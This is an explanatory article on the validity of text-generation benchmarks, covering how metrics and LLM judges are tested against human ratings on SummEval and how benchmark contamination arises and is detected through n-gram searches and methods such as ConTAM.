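# Data contamination and outdated systems in text-generation benchmarks

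## What text-generation benchmarks measure and what their validity depends on

A text-generation benchmark is a fixed set of inputs on which researchers compare the texts that different models write. The inputs may be news articles to summarise, sentences to translate, conversations to continue or programming tasks to solve. Most benchmarks also include references, which are examples of good output, usually written by a person. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and to show progress. Researchers also use benchmarks to test whether an automatic scoring method can replace human readers. In both cases, results can mislead if a model was trained on the test material or if the texts in the benchmark come from systems much weaker than current ones.

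### Why written output is hard to score

Natural language generation (NLG) tasks, such as summarization, "are inherently open-ended and lack a unique correct output", as Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025) write in *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability*. Two editors can condense the same article into different sentences and both do the job well. A program can therefore not check a summary by matching it to a single right answer, as it can with an arithmetic problem. Either people have to rate each text, which is slow and expensive, or an evaluator has to, meaning any automatic method that gives a text a score.

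The oldest metrics still widely used count the words an output shares with a reference text. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how many of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of similar counts for summaries, which emphasize how much of the reference's wording the summary contains. Learned metrics use neural networks instead of exact matches. For example, BERTScore compares words through the internal representations of the language model BERT, so synonyms can raise the score. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the text and a description of what to look for, then returns a score or picks the better of two texts. It can work without a reference.

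Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 text-generation papers from four conferences. The share using an LLM judge rose from fewer than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years from 2020. About 95% of the papers still reported automatic metrics, with BLEU and ROUGE among the most common.

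Comparing generated texts with references becomes less valid as models improve. Reiter (2026) argues in *NLG Evaluation* that if a generated text may be better than what a person would write, its distance from a human-written text doesn't measure its quality. This had already happened in summarisation before the current generation of models. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021), experts rated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5. The reference summaries averaged 3.26 for coherence, while those of BART, a model from 2019, averaged 4.18. Many of the references were bullet points run together into a paragraph, and some contained click-bait for other articles. ROUGE scores on this material therefore partly measure resemblance to mediocre summaries.

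### Scoring models and testing evaluators

Researchers use benchmarks to score models and to test evaluators, two uses that are easy to confuse because both produce a table of numbers. To score models, a researcher keeps the inputs and the evaluator fixed and varies the model. Testing evaluators is called meta-evaluation. The researcher runs different evaluators on the same collection of texts, which people have already rated, and measures how closely each evaluator's scores follow the human ratings. A collection of inputs, outputs and human ratings made for this purpose is called a meta-evaluation benchmark.

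In SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues scored 23 summarisation models and found that those with large-scale pretraining, such as BART, Pegasus and T5, did best on most qualities. They also used the same material to test 14 automatic metrics, which agreed poorly with expert ratings, especially on coherence.

The two uses are also linked, because a model's score is only as reliable as the evaluator that produced it, and the evidence for an evaluator often comes from someone else's meta-evaluation benchmark. In Yang and colleagues' sample, only 254 of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge reported comparing it with human ratings of their own outputs or criteria. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to report the judge's correlation on a public meta-evaluation benchmark if one covers the quality in question, and otherwise to collect ratings for a subset. This advice is reasonable, but it means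 a defect in one popular benchmark can affect the scores of many models.

### The parts of a meta-evaluation benchmark

Hu and colleagues give a notation that fits most of these benchmarks. There are n inputs and m systems, and each system writes one output for each input, which makes n × m texts. The text that system j wrote for input i has a human rating hᵢⱼ, usually the average over several raters, and a score xᵢⱼ from the evaluator under test. In SummEval n is 100 articles and m is 16 systems, so there are 1,600 summaries. Each has ratings for four qualities:

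- coherence: whether the sentences build into an organised whole;
- consistency: whether the article supports every statement in the summary;
- fluency: whether the individual sentences are well formed;
- relevance: whether the summary picks out the important content and leaves out the rest.

Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary. When Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, the correlation between experts and crowd workers was close to zero. The experts also disagreed considerably with one another at first. Their agreement coefficient (1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 only after a second round, in which they revisited the disputed cases and could see one another's scores. Most later work uses the expert ratings, and the choice has large effects. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared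 the summary quality estimated from a panel of seven LLM judges with the quality estimated from people. The rank correlation was 0.41 with all eight human raters and 0.69 with the three experts alone.

The usual measure of agreement is a correlation. Spearman's correlation, written ρ, compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Input-level Spearman correlation applies it to the m outputs for one input at a time and then averages over the inputs:

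(1/n) · Σᵢ ρ(hᵢ₁ … hᵢₘ , xᵢ₁ … xᵢₘ)

Take an invented case in which four systems have summarised one article.

| Summary | Human rating | Human rank | Evaluator score | Evaluator rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.7 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4.0 | 2 | 0.60 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3.3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2.0 | 4 | 0.31 | 4 | 0 |

Without ties, ρ equals 1 − 6S/(m(m² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences. Here ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8, because the evaluator swapped B and C but ranked the others correctly. If the same evaluator scored 0.2 on a second article, its average over the two would be 0.5. ρ depends only on the order, so the human ratings and the evaluator's scores can be on different scales.

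Ties complicate rank correlation because tied texts share the average of their ranks, and an evaluator that separates them can lose credit even when it is right. Hu and colleagues built an example with four summaries whose ratings from three ordinary raters are (2, 3, 4), (3, 3, 3), (3, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 4). The first three tie at an average of 3, and the fourth is slightly ahead. Suppose that perfectly accurate experts, using a ten-point scale, would give the four summaries 6, 5, 6 and 6, and that an evaluator gives them 6.1, 4.9, 6.2 and 5.9. The evaluator's correlation with the experts is 0.77, the highest that any evaluator with four distinct scores could reach here, but its correlation with the ordinary raters is −0.26.

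The example is artificial, but SummEval has the features that produce it. All three experts gave a 5 for consistency to 1,306 of the 1,600 summaries, or about 13 of the 16 for an average article, which leaves few summaries to rank. Small gaps between averaged ratings also seem to carry little information. Hu and colleagues asked two new annotators to compare pairs of SummEval summaries. When all three original raters had placed one summary a full point above the other, the new judgements matched the original order 88% of the time. When only one of the three had done so, they matched 42% of the time.

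*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes input-level correlation from two other ways of grouping the scores. For n inputs and m systems, global correlation pools all n × m texts into one list. System-level correlation averages each system's scores over all inputs, then compares the m averages. System-level agreement is what matters for ranking models. Filtering individual texts requires agreement on single outputs, called segment-level agreement, which input-level and global correlation measure.

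Fabbri and colleagues reported system-level agreement using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that the metric and the experts rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For coherence, tau was 0.25 for ROUGE-1 and 0.07 for ROUGE-L, two common versions of ROUGE. Ignoring ties, ROUGE-1 matched the experts' order for about 62% of pairs and ROUGE-L for about 54%, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

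The choice of correlation measure can determine which evaluator ranks first. Gao and colleagues compared twelve combinations of grouping and coefficient, and any two led to different rankings of the metrics. When Hu and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on SummEval, GPT-4 Turbo came first and Phi-4 third by Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. By Spearman's correlation, Phi-4 came first and GPT-4 Turbo third. A reported "correlation with human ratings" therefore means little without knowing the grouping, the coefficient and the raters.

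### SummEval in 2026

The summarisation models behind SummEval date from 2017 to 2019, yet researchers still test new judges on their output. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (October 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over five score levels. Before any correction, the average within-article correlation was 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.65 for Jev. In *AGORA*, Ahn (November 2026) combined five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reached 0.52 by plain averaging and 0.56 by giving the more reliable judges more weight.

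Yamamoto and Kuroki rank the 16 summaries of each article by the average of the four qualities. Ahn correlates scores across the whole set for each quality separately and then averages the four results. The figures measure different things about the same 1,600 texts, so we can't conclude from them that one judge beats a panel of five.

*SLMJury* (2026) applies the same test to 16 small language models. The Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families agreed best with the experts, and the smallest models hardly agreed with them. Within the LLaMA family, Pearson's correlation was 0.38 for a model with eight billion parameters and about zero for one with a billion. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a study of judges that work in groups, uses 700 of SummEval's article-summary pairs.

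Some studies use the SummEval summaries to examine how a judge behaves without first checking whether it agrees with people. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score the summaries twice, once with 5 as the best mark and once with 1. After conversion to a common scale, GPT-4o mini's two scores matched in 65% of cases, compared with 90% when it repeated the original task. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 82% and 86%. This comparison does not use the human ratings, but it still relies on the old summaries, and a judge may behave differently on texts whose faults are harder to find.

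### Two assumptions behind a valid score

A benchmark's validity depends partly on the test material being new to the model under evaluation. Contamination is the presence of that material, word for word or reworded, in the model's training data. A summariser trained on the test articles and their reference summaries can reproduce what it remembers, which inflates its score above what it would get on new articles. Reiter points out that developers train large language models on the internet, so an evaluation built from internet data "may not mean much". SummEval uses news stories and released its human ratings along with the summaries. A judge model with recent training data could have seen all of this material, which is a reason to check but not proof that any particular judge did.

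The other assumption is that the rated systems resemble the systems that the conclusion is about. A correlation on SummEval describes how well a judge orders the summaries of 16 models from 2017 to 2019. Anyone who then trusts the judge to rank today's models is assuming that today's summaries differ from one another in similar ways, and by margins that the judge can still detect. Fabbri and colleagues built SummEval partly because of this problem, since the older collections of ratings covered summaries of lower quality than the models of the time produced. Ahn concludes that each new setting needs a fresh set of a few hundred human-rated items, because a judge's validity changes with the systems it scores.

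When a benchmark is used to score models, the most important assumption is that the models have not seen the test material. The age of other systems does no direct harm, because the conclusion is about the model being scored. Older systems can still affect the evaluation indirectly. If an LLM judge assigns the score and the evidence for that judge's reliability comes from old summaries, the score is less well supported. Careful human ratings of the model's own outputs avoid this problem but do not address contamination.

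When a benchmark is used to test evaluators, its old systems must always resemble the new ones. Contamination matters when the evaluator is itself a trained model, since a model trained on the human ratings may reproduce them and appear to judge better than it does. BLEU and ROUGE only count matching words, so they have no training data to contaminate. It also matters little whether SummEval's 16 summarisers were trained on the articles they summarised, because the evaluator has to assess the summaries regardless of how they were produced.

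Either assumption can fail while the other holds. If models from 2019 summarised new articles, the articles would be unseen but the summaries would be out of date. The newest model's summaries of SummEval's articles would be current, but those articles have been public for years. Hu and colleagues cite "outdated generation systems and potential data contamination" as part of their reason for building a replacement. They measure neither problem on SummEval, so their warning is a reason to investigate a particular benchmark but doesn't establish how far its scores are off.

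## Listing the ways test material can reach a model or a judge

An auditor checking for contamination first lists which parts of the test material could have leaked, in what form, at what stage of training or use, and into which model. The later checks depend on this list because a search for leaked reference summaries won't find leaked articles, and a clean pretraining corpus doesn't rule out a leak in data the developer added afterwards.

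### Parts and forms of the test material

A model's training data may contain only a benchmark's inputs (source-only contamination), only its references (target-only contamination), or the two paired together (full contamination). For a summariser, having trained on the article may help with names and facts but doesn't supply the summary. A summariser that has trained on the references may reproduce one it has memorised.

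The copy in the training data may be exact, reworded or translated. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) suggests asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. If so, the item itself has leaked, even if the model saw only a paraphrase or a translation. If not, the model has seen the material used to build the item. CNN/DailyMail, the dataset behind SummEval, has this second problem. Its articles and the bullet points that serve as references were on the two news sites before the dataset existed, so keeping the test set private would not have kept them out of a web crawl.

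Reworded and translated copies of test items are harder to find than exact ones. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items with the same content as a test item but different wording. Standard filters miss such items. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training corpus translated across 36 languages. The corpus's developers removed test material from the English documents before translating them, because a translated test item can escape a check for overlapping text.

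### Pretraining data

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known audit of a pretraining corpus for the presence of generation datasets. The corpus was C4, a filtered web crawl from April 2019 with 365 million documents, used to train T5 and other models. Dodge and colleagues searched it for the target texts of five test sets and counted exact matches, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation.

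| Test set | Task | Targets found in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| TIFU-short | One-sentence summaries of Reddit posts | 24.88% |
| XSum | One-sentence summaries of news articles | 15.49% |
| AMR-to-text | Sentences from graphs of their meaning | 10.43% |
| WikiBio | Biographies from tables of facts | 3.72% |
| TIFU-long | Longer summaries of Reddit posts | 1.87% |

A long text is less likely than a short one to match exactly, so the gap between the two TIFU sets doesn't show that one leaked more than the other. The search also covered only the targets, so the counts don't show whether the inputs leaked. An XSum target is the introductory sentence of a BBC article, and the rest of the article, which serves as the input, may well have been on the same page.

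Accounts differ on how these texts got into C4. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) write in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that the audit found test splits that a crawler had collected from GitHub. But Dodge and colleagues, who carried out the audit, report no input-and-label contamination from datasets hosted on the web. The matches more likely came from the pages that the dataset builders used as sources. If so, hiding the dataset files would not have prevented them.

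C4 is now an old corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searches three other corpora, the latest of which is a crawl from January 2025, and finds that new benchmarks are clean at first but gradually appear in later crawls. HumanEval, a set of programming problems with reference solutions, was still relatively clean.

A model can be contaminated even if the crawl is clean. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four public base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. Given a few solved examples and a new problem, some of them went on to write out other HumanEval problems that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems together with their reference code, MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1%, and Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%.

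The count requires a word-for-word match of both problem and solution, so a high figure is strong evidence of full contamination. A low figure is weaker evidence that a model is clean, because a model can learn from text without ever reproducing it word for word. None of the 20 benchmarks in the test is a summarisation or translation set.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, lists three ways test material can enter training data: web pages that quote benchmark items, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include test splits. The developers removed 197,149 matches from 88,625 documents, but only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. An auditor who reads that training data are "decontaminated" therefore has to check whether this covers the benchmark in question.

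### Later training

After pretraining, developers train a model on instructions, example answers and comparisons between answers. These datasets are much smaller than a web crawl, but they can also contain test prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, lists several cases, including overlap between HumanEval and Evol-CodeAlpaca, a collection of coding instructions. Overlap here means that a training prompt and a test prompt share a run of eight words or tokens, which shows that the model was exposed to the test inputs but not whether it also saw the solutions.

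Benchmarks for open-ended writing have the same problem on a small scale. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that a check of 12,999 training prompts against five benchmarks flagged 27, of which 12 matched WritingBench and 15 matched Creative Writing v3. All 27 came from one dataset, DeepWriting-20K. The researchers removed them before training, but anyone who trains on the unfiltered dataset would include them.

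Target-only leaks can arise without anyone copying the test set. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) reports that in a benchmark for translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German, 32% of the test samples had a German target that also occurred in the training data. With a looser match, the share was 50%. Ancient texts contain many set phrases, so an ordinary random split can put the same sentence in both the training and test sets.

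Test material can also reach a model through training on another model's answers. Sainz and colleagues (2023) warn that a model may inherit contamination from a closed "teacher" model this way. An audit of the student model's own data might miss the leak, because the teacher's answers need not repeat the test items word for word.

### Submissions to commercial services

Researchers can also leak a benchmark by testing a model on it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed papers from late 2022 to October 2023 that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. OpenAI's policy let it train on what people typed into the ChatGPT website. From March 2023, the policy excluded data sent through the API, the interface for programs.

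Of 212 relevant papers, 90 had used the website, and together they had submitted about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. For more than half of the datasets, they had submitted over 95% of the split in question. These datasets included four collections for testing evaluators (SummEval, RealSumm, NEWSROOM and OpenMEVA), human error annotations from the 2022 WMT translation task, and the test set of SAMSum, which consists of dialogues and their summaries. The share was between 5% and 50% for XSum's test set and below 5% for CNN/DailyMail's.

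These figures count text that OpenAI could have trained on under its policy, whether or not it did. Some may be too high, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a paper had used the whole dataset unless it mentioned sampling. Others may be too low, because many experiments are never published.

The survey doesn't systematically record which parts of each item the researchers sent. In several papers, they sent the correct outputs too, either as examples in the prompt or to have ChatGPT compare a text with its reference, which fully exposed those items. A company would find it hard to filter this material out, because the test text sits inside a longer prompt and the researcher may have shortened or altered it.

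The survey is now three years old and covers one company's models. For a newer service, an auditor has to read the data policy that applied on the day of each test and ask colleagues which benchmarks they pasted into a chat window.

### Search during the test

A model with web access can find test material while it is taking the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that search the web before answering medical questions. It distinguishes three kinds of search result: links that only identify the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that give the question with its answer.

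Tongyi Deep Research, the main system tested, retrieved the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another exam set.

The study doesn't cover generated text, but a similar leak could happen there. A system with web access, asked to summarise a CNN article, could open the original page and find the bullet points used as the reference summary. Angulo and colleagues point out that this kind of exposure happens during a single run, so a benchmark's publisher can't rule it out in advance. The auditor needs to record for each run whether search was on and which pages the system opened.

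### Public registers of leaks

The largest collection of reported cases comes from CONDA, a 2024 workshop on data contamination. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) contains 566 entries from 23 contributors. Each entry gives the share of a dataset that someone found in a particular corpus or model, which can be zero. The report also gives counts of 432 positive and 144 negative entries, which add up to 576 rather than 566.

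The register lists positive findings for XSum in four corpora (C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama v2) and three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2). It also lists SAMSum for RedPajama v2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the translation benchmark FLORES for Claude 3 Opus, BLOOMZ and mT0. A dataset is listed if any share of its development or test split was found, so an entry can represent a handful of items or the whole set. The contributors also used different methods. CNN/DailyMail and SummEval are absent, which means only that nobody had submitted a positive finding for them.

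*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) has a newer table, but the results in it come from 2024 studies of models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The table lists FLORES as contaminated in all seven open models that those studies checked, and XL-Sum, a multilingual set of news summaries, in five of the seven. The register and the table are useful for spotting datasets with a history of leaks, but they can't show that a current model is uncontaminated.

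### What a judge may have seen

An LLM judge needs separate entries because the answers it could have memorised are the human ratings, not the reference summaries. Having trained on the articles might also help it detect factual errors.

There is direct evidence that evaluators have trained on test inputs. RewardBench tests reward models, evaluators trained to predict which of several answers people prefer. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that 673 RewardBench prompts shared a run of more than seven words or tokens with the training data of its reward models. A larger collection, Preference 700K, overlapped with 800 prompts.

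The developers then cleaned their data, retrained the models with the same settings and got higher scores, so the overlap doesn't seem to explain the good results, although the cleaned data still matched 460 prompts. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people because most earlier benchmarks of this kind had reused prompts from public evaluations.

The evidence shows only that the rated outputs could have reached a model or a judge. Researchers pasted nearly all of SummEval into ChatGPT, and someone testing a judge normally sends the article and the summary but withholds the rating for comparison. Anyone can also download the summaries and ratings from Hugging Face, the dataset site that *Beyond Consensus* used.

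No one appears to have published a test of whether any judge has memorised the ratings, and users of closed models can't check by inspecting the training data. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), a study of one of the judges recently tested on SummEval, states that it cannot rule out contamination because Jev's training data are not public. It looks for indirect signs instead.

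The instructions to the human raters may have leaked as well. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) compares how three papers asked judges to rate fluency on SummEval. Only one used the benchmark's own definition, and another gave no definition. A judge that had memorised the original instructions could apply the benchmark's definition even if its prompt lacked it. This advantage is probably small compared with knowing the ratings.

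### Judges that share training data with the model they score

A judge can also favour a model because of how the model learned to write. Suppose a developer trains a smaller "student" model on thousands of example answers written by GPT-4o, then uses GPT-4o to judge the student. GPT-4o may reward features of its own style in the student's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this preference leakage. It can happen without any test item leaking, so it isn't contamination in the sense used here, but like contamination it can inflate a score.

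They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two sets of open-ended questions. Write W(i,j) for the share of comparisons that student i wins when the teacher of student j is the judge, and A(i,j) for the average of W(i,i) and W(i,j). The preference leakage score for a pair of students is

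½ · [ (W(i,i) − A(i,j)) / A(i,j) + (W(j,j) − A(j,i)) / A(j,i) ]

If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is, the score is 10/50, or 20%. The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for those of Llama and Gemini, and about zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Bias is therefore common but does not always appear, and no standard correction would fit every pair.

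The effect shrank as the relation became more distant. It was still about 20% when the training answers came from a model that had itself learned from the judge. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a sibling of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for a student of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% for older relatives such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The effect also depended on the kind of training, with a score of 5.2% for students that had learned from the teacher's choices between answers instead of copying its answers.

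The main experiment used no human ratings, so it shows that the judges disagreed, each favouring its own students, but not which judge was right. In a follow-up that supports the explanation by style, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic features, and the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Asking a judge whether it recognises its student doesn't work as a check, because the judges did about as well as guessing.

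### An exposure table for SummEval

The table below is for someone who wants to test a recent commercial model as a judge on SummEval. Many of its entries are "unknown", which Angulo and colleagues accept as a valid answer in their disclosure form. Two people should fill in such a table separately. When two outside coders applied Angulo and colleagues' scheme to 29 documents, their median agreement was low (0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), mostly because they differed on when a category applied.

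"Likely" in the table is inferred from how widely available the text is. To score a summariser on the same articles, the auditor would fill in the last row for the judge and, for the summariser, the rows on articles, references, altered copies and search.

| Material or route | How it could reach the judge | Documented exposure | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | News sites, copies of CNN/DailyMail, user submissions | Dodge and colleagues name CNN/DailyMail as built from web text, without a count | Likely, extent unknown |
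| Reference summaries | The same news pages and dataset copies | No count for CNN/DailyMail | Likely, perhaps paired with the articles |
| Rated summaries | Public dataset files, user submissions | Balloccu and colleagues: over 95% of SummEval submitted to ChatGPT | Possible for OpenAI's models, unknown for others |
| Human ratings | The same public dataset files | None | Unknown |
| Reworded or translated copies | Synthetic or translated training data | None for SummEval | Unknown |
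| Search during the test | Web access while judging | None for SummEval | None if search is off, otherwise check the logs |
| Training data shared with the rated systems | Systems trained on the judge's answers | None for SummEval | None for the 16 original systems, which are older than LLM judges; check any system added later |

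## Searching the training data for test items

An auditor who has the training corpus can search it for the test items. The usual search looks for n-gram overlap, or runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the words or parts of words into which a program splits text) that a test item shares with a training document. This works mainly for open models, because most commercial developers don't release their training data. Without that data, an auditor has to test the model itself.

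### From raw text to a flagged item

The auditor first puts the benchmark and the corpus into the same form, so that a capital letter or a comma doesn't hide a match. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open pretraining dataset, uses a typical procedure. It converts variants of the same character to one form, lower-cases everything, splits the text into words and drops common ones such as "the". This preparation can add very few matches. For the hieroglyphic translation benchmark described earlier, *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* reports 15 exact matches among 50 German targets before it and 16 after.

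The next choice is n. A small n also catches stock phrases, while a large n misses edited copies. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) compared values of n across several datasets and concluded that a reasonable choice depends on the length of the test texts. A reference shorter than n tokens can never match because it contains no n-gram. *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (2022) used 15-grams but counted a shorter sentence as a match if the whole sentence occurred in a training example.

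To find matches quickly, the auditor builds an index of either the benchmark or the corpus. A benchmark index is small, but each new benchmark requires another pass through the training data. A corpus index takes longer to build but can be reused for any number of benchmarks. *Infini-gram mini* indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine, with an index 44% the size of the text. Counting how often a string occurs then takes seconds.

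The last steps are to compute what share of each test item matches and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a 40-token reference shares one run of 30 tokens with a web page. The match covers 75% of the reference, so a 70% threshold flags it. A paraphrase that shares no run of eight tokens with the reference scores zero in an 8-gram search, even if it reveals the same content.

Counting overlap in tokens or in n-grams can change whether a test item is flagged. If a 30-token passage of a 40-token reference appears in the training data, the match covers 75% of the tokens but only 23 of the 33 overlapping 8-grams, or 69.7%. A threshold of 70%, for example, would flag this reference only if the rule counts tokens.

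Developers have used very different rules to search training data for test items (*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, 2024; Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, 2024). The table also includes two research audits. One of them, *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), is a controlled translation study.

| Search | What counts as a match | When the item is contaminated |
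|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark | Any match |
| PaLM | 8-gram | At least 70% of the item's 8-grams match |
| GPT-4 | 50 characters | Any of three random substrings matches |
| Llama 2 | 10 or more tokens, with up to four mismatches | Matches cover at least 80% of the tokens |
| *Infini-gram mini* | 50 characters | At least 80% of the substrings match |
| *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* | 8 tokens | The longest match covers more than 70% |

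A developer who searches the data before training can delete the documents that match test items, but an auditor who searches it after training can only flag the affected items and report the score without them.

### Inputs, references and pairs

A search should check for input articles and reference summaries separately, because only a leaked reference supplies the summary. The model still has to connect that summary with the right article, so the clearest evidence of full contamination is a single document that contains both. Matches in two unrelated documents are weaker evidence, because nothing in the training data links them.

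Audits of translation benchmarks have mostly searched for reference translations. *Data Portraits* (2023) searched the Pile, a public training corpus, for test sets from WMT, an annual translation competition. It left out the source texts because they are typically published English news articles. Older test sets overlapped most, but the Pile also contained a complete document from the 2020 English–Inuktitut set. *Prompting PaLM for Translation* likewise found that PaLM's training data overlapped much more with the older French–English and German–English sets than with newer ones. It too searched only for references, assuming that the corpus held few paired translations.

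For summarisation, *PEGASUS* (2019) partly fills a gap in the evidence on CNN/DailyMail. It compared reference summaries from four datasets with every document in C4, measuring the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also occurred in the document, with match thresholds of 80% and 100%. Between 15% and 20% of XSum's summaries matched, and the overlap for CNN/DailyMail, Reddit TIFU and WikiHow was not significant. This measure suits CNN/DailyMail better than an exact search for the whole summary, because a summary's bullet points don't have to be next to each other on the page. The result applies only to C4, a crawl from 2019.

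Some current tools score the parts of a test item separately. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the first version of its search failed on DROP, a benchmark of short questions about a passage. The current version matches mainly on the question and uses the answer and passage as supporting evidence when the question is short or edited. *K2-Horizon* uses a modified version of the same tool, which treats a copied question as weaker evidence than a complete copy of the item.

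Other pipelines check only one side of each training example. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares benchmark questions with the user's part of each fine-tuning example. This suits a benchmark of questions, but it would miss a reference summary that appeared only in the model's part.

### ConTAM: judging a measure by its effect

There is no definitive list of contaminated test items, so it is hard to know which rule in the table is best. Singh and colleagues' Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM) compares overlap measures by whether the model has an advantage on the items each measure flags.

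For each measure and threshold, they divide the benchmark into flagged and clean items and compute the estimated performance gain (EPG):

EPG = score on the whole benchmark − score on the clean items

A large gain could still be chance if few clean items remain. They therefore divide it by its standard error:

z = EPG / (σ/√N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the whole benchmark and N is the number of clean items. For each model and benchmark, they choose the threshold with the highest z.

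In an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model answers 60% correctly. A threshold flags 200 questions, and the model answers 55% of the other 800 correctly. The EPG is 5 percentage points, σ is about 0.49, and z is 2.9. If a looser threshold flagged 600 questions and the EPG were still 5 points, z would be only 2.0. When two thresholds give the same gain, the method therefore selects the one that flags fewer items.

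EPG can be plotted against the share of items flagged as the threshold loosens. If the curve rises, the model does well on the newly flagged items, which suggests real leaks. If it falls, the newly flagged items are probably false alarms.

Singh and colleagues applied the method to 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from the Llama 1 family and three from the Pythia family, whose training corpora they could search. They compared four measures:

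- token-match, based on GPT-3's search: the share of the item's tokens that lie inside any matching n-gram;
- n-gram-match, from PaLM's: the share of the item's n-grams that match;
- token-extend, from Llama 2's: like token-match, but a match can continue past a few differing tokens;
- longest-match, a new measure: the share of the item's tokens in the longest single match.

Suppose a 40-token reference shares a separate ten-token run with each of three unrelated pages. Token-match gives 75%, as if most of the reference had leaked, while longest-match gives 25%.

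Longest-match detected a statistically significant gain for 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other measures. Only longest-match detected a gain on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, or on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. No measure detected a gain on COPA, SIQA or DM Contest. For the largest Llama model, the best measure gave an estimated gain of 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

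Searches with n above 8 missed leaks on almost every benchmark. A copy with every tenth word changed still contains runs of nine words, which are long enough for an 8-gram search to find but too short for a 10-gram search. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, 33.8% of items had some overlap at n = 10 and 67.9% at n = 8. The estimated gain for the largest Llama model was also higher at n = 8, so the extra matches were not just common phrases.

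Singh and colleagues also tried ignoring matches that appeared in the corpus fewer than a minimum number of times, with minimums from 5 to 100. Raising the minimum either made no difference or excluded items on which the models had an advantage. They conclude that the searches for GPT-3 and PaLM were probably too strict, which may be why those developers found little effect from contamination. Allowing mismatches inside a run, as Llama 2's search did, hardly changed which items ranked as most contaminated.

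The best thresholds for longest-match were between 5% and 23%, far below the 70% or 80% in the table, and varied little between models within a benchmark. At such thresholds, a single 8-token match can be enough to flag a 40-token reference, because it covers 20% of the tokens. None of the 13 benchmarks is a summarisation or translation set, so these values don't transfer directly to those tasks, but they are a good reason to try several thresholds.

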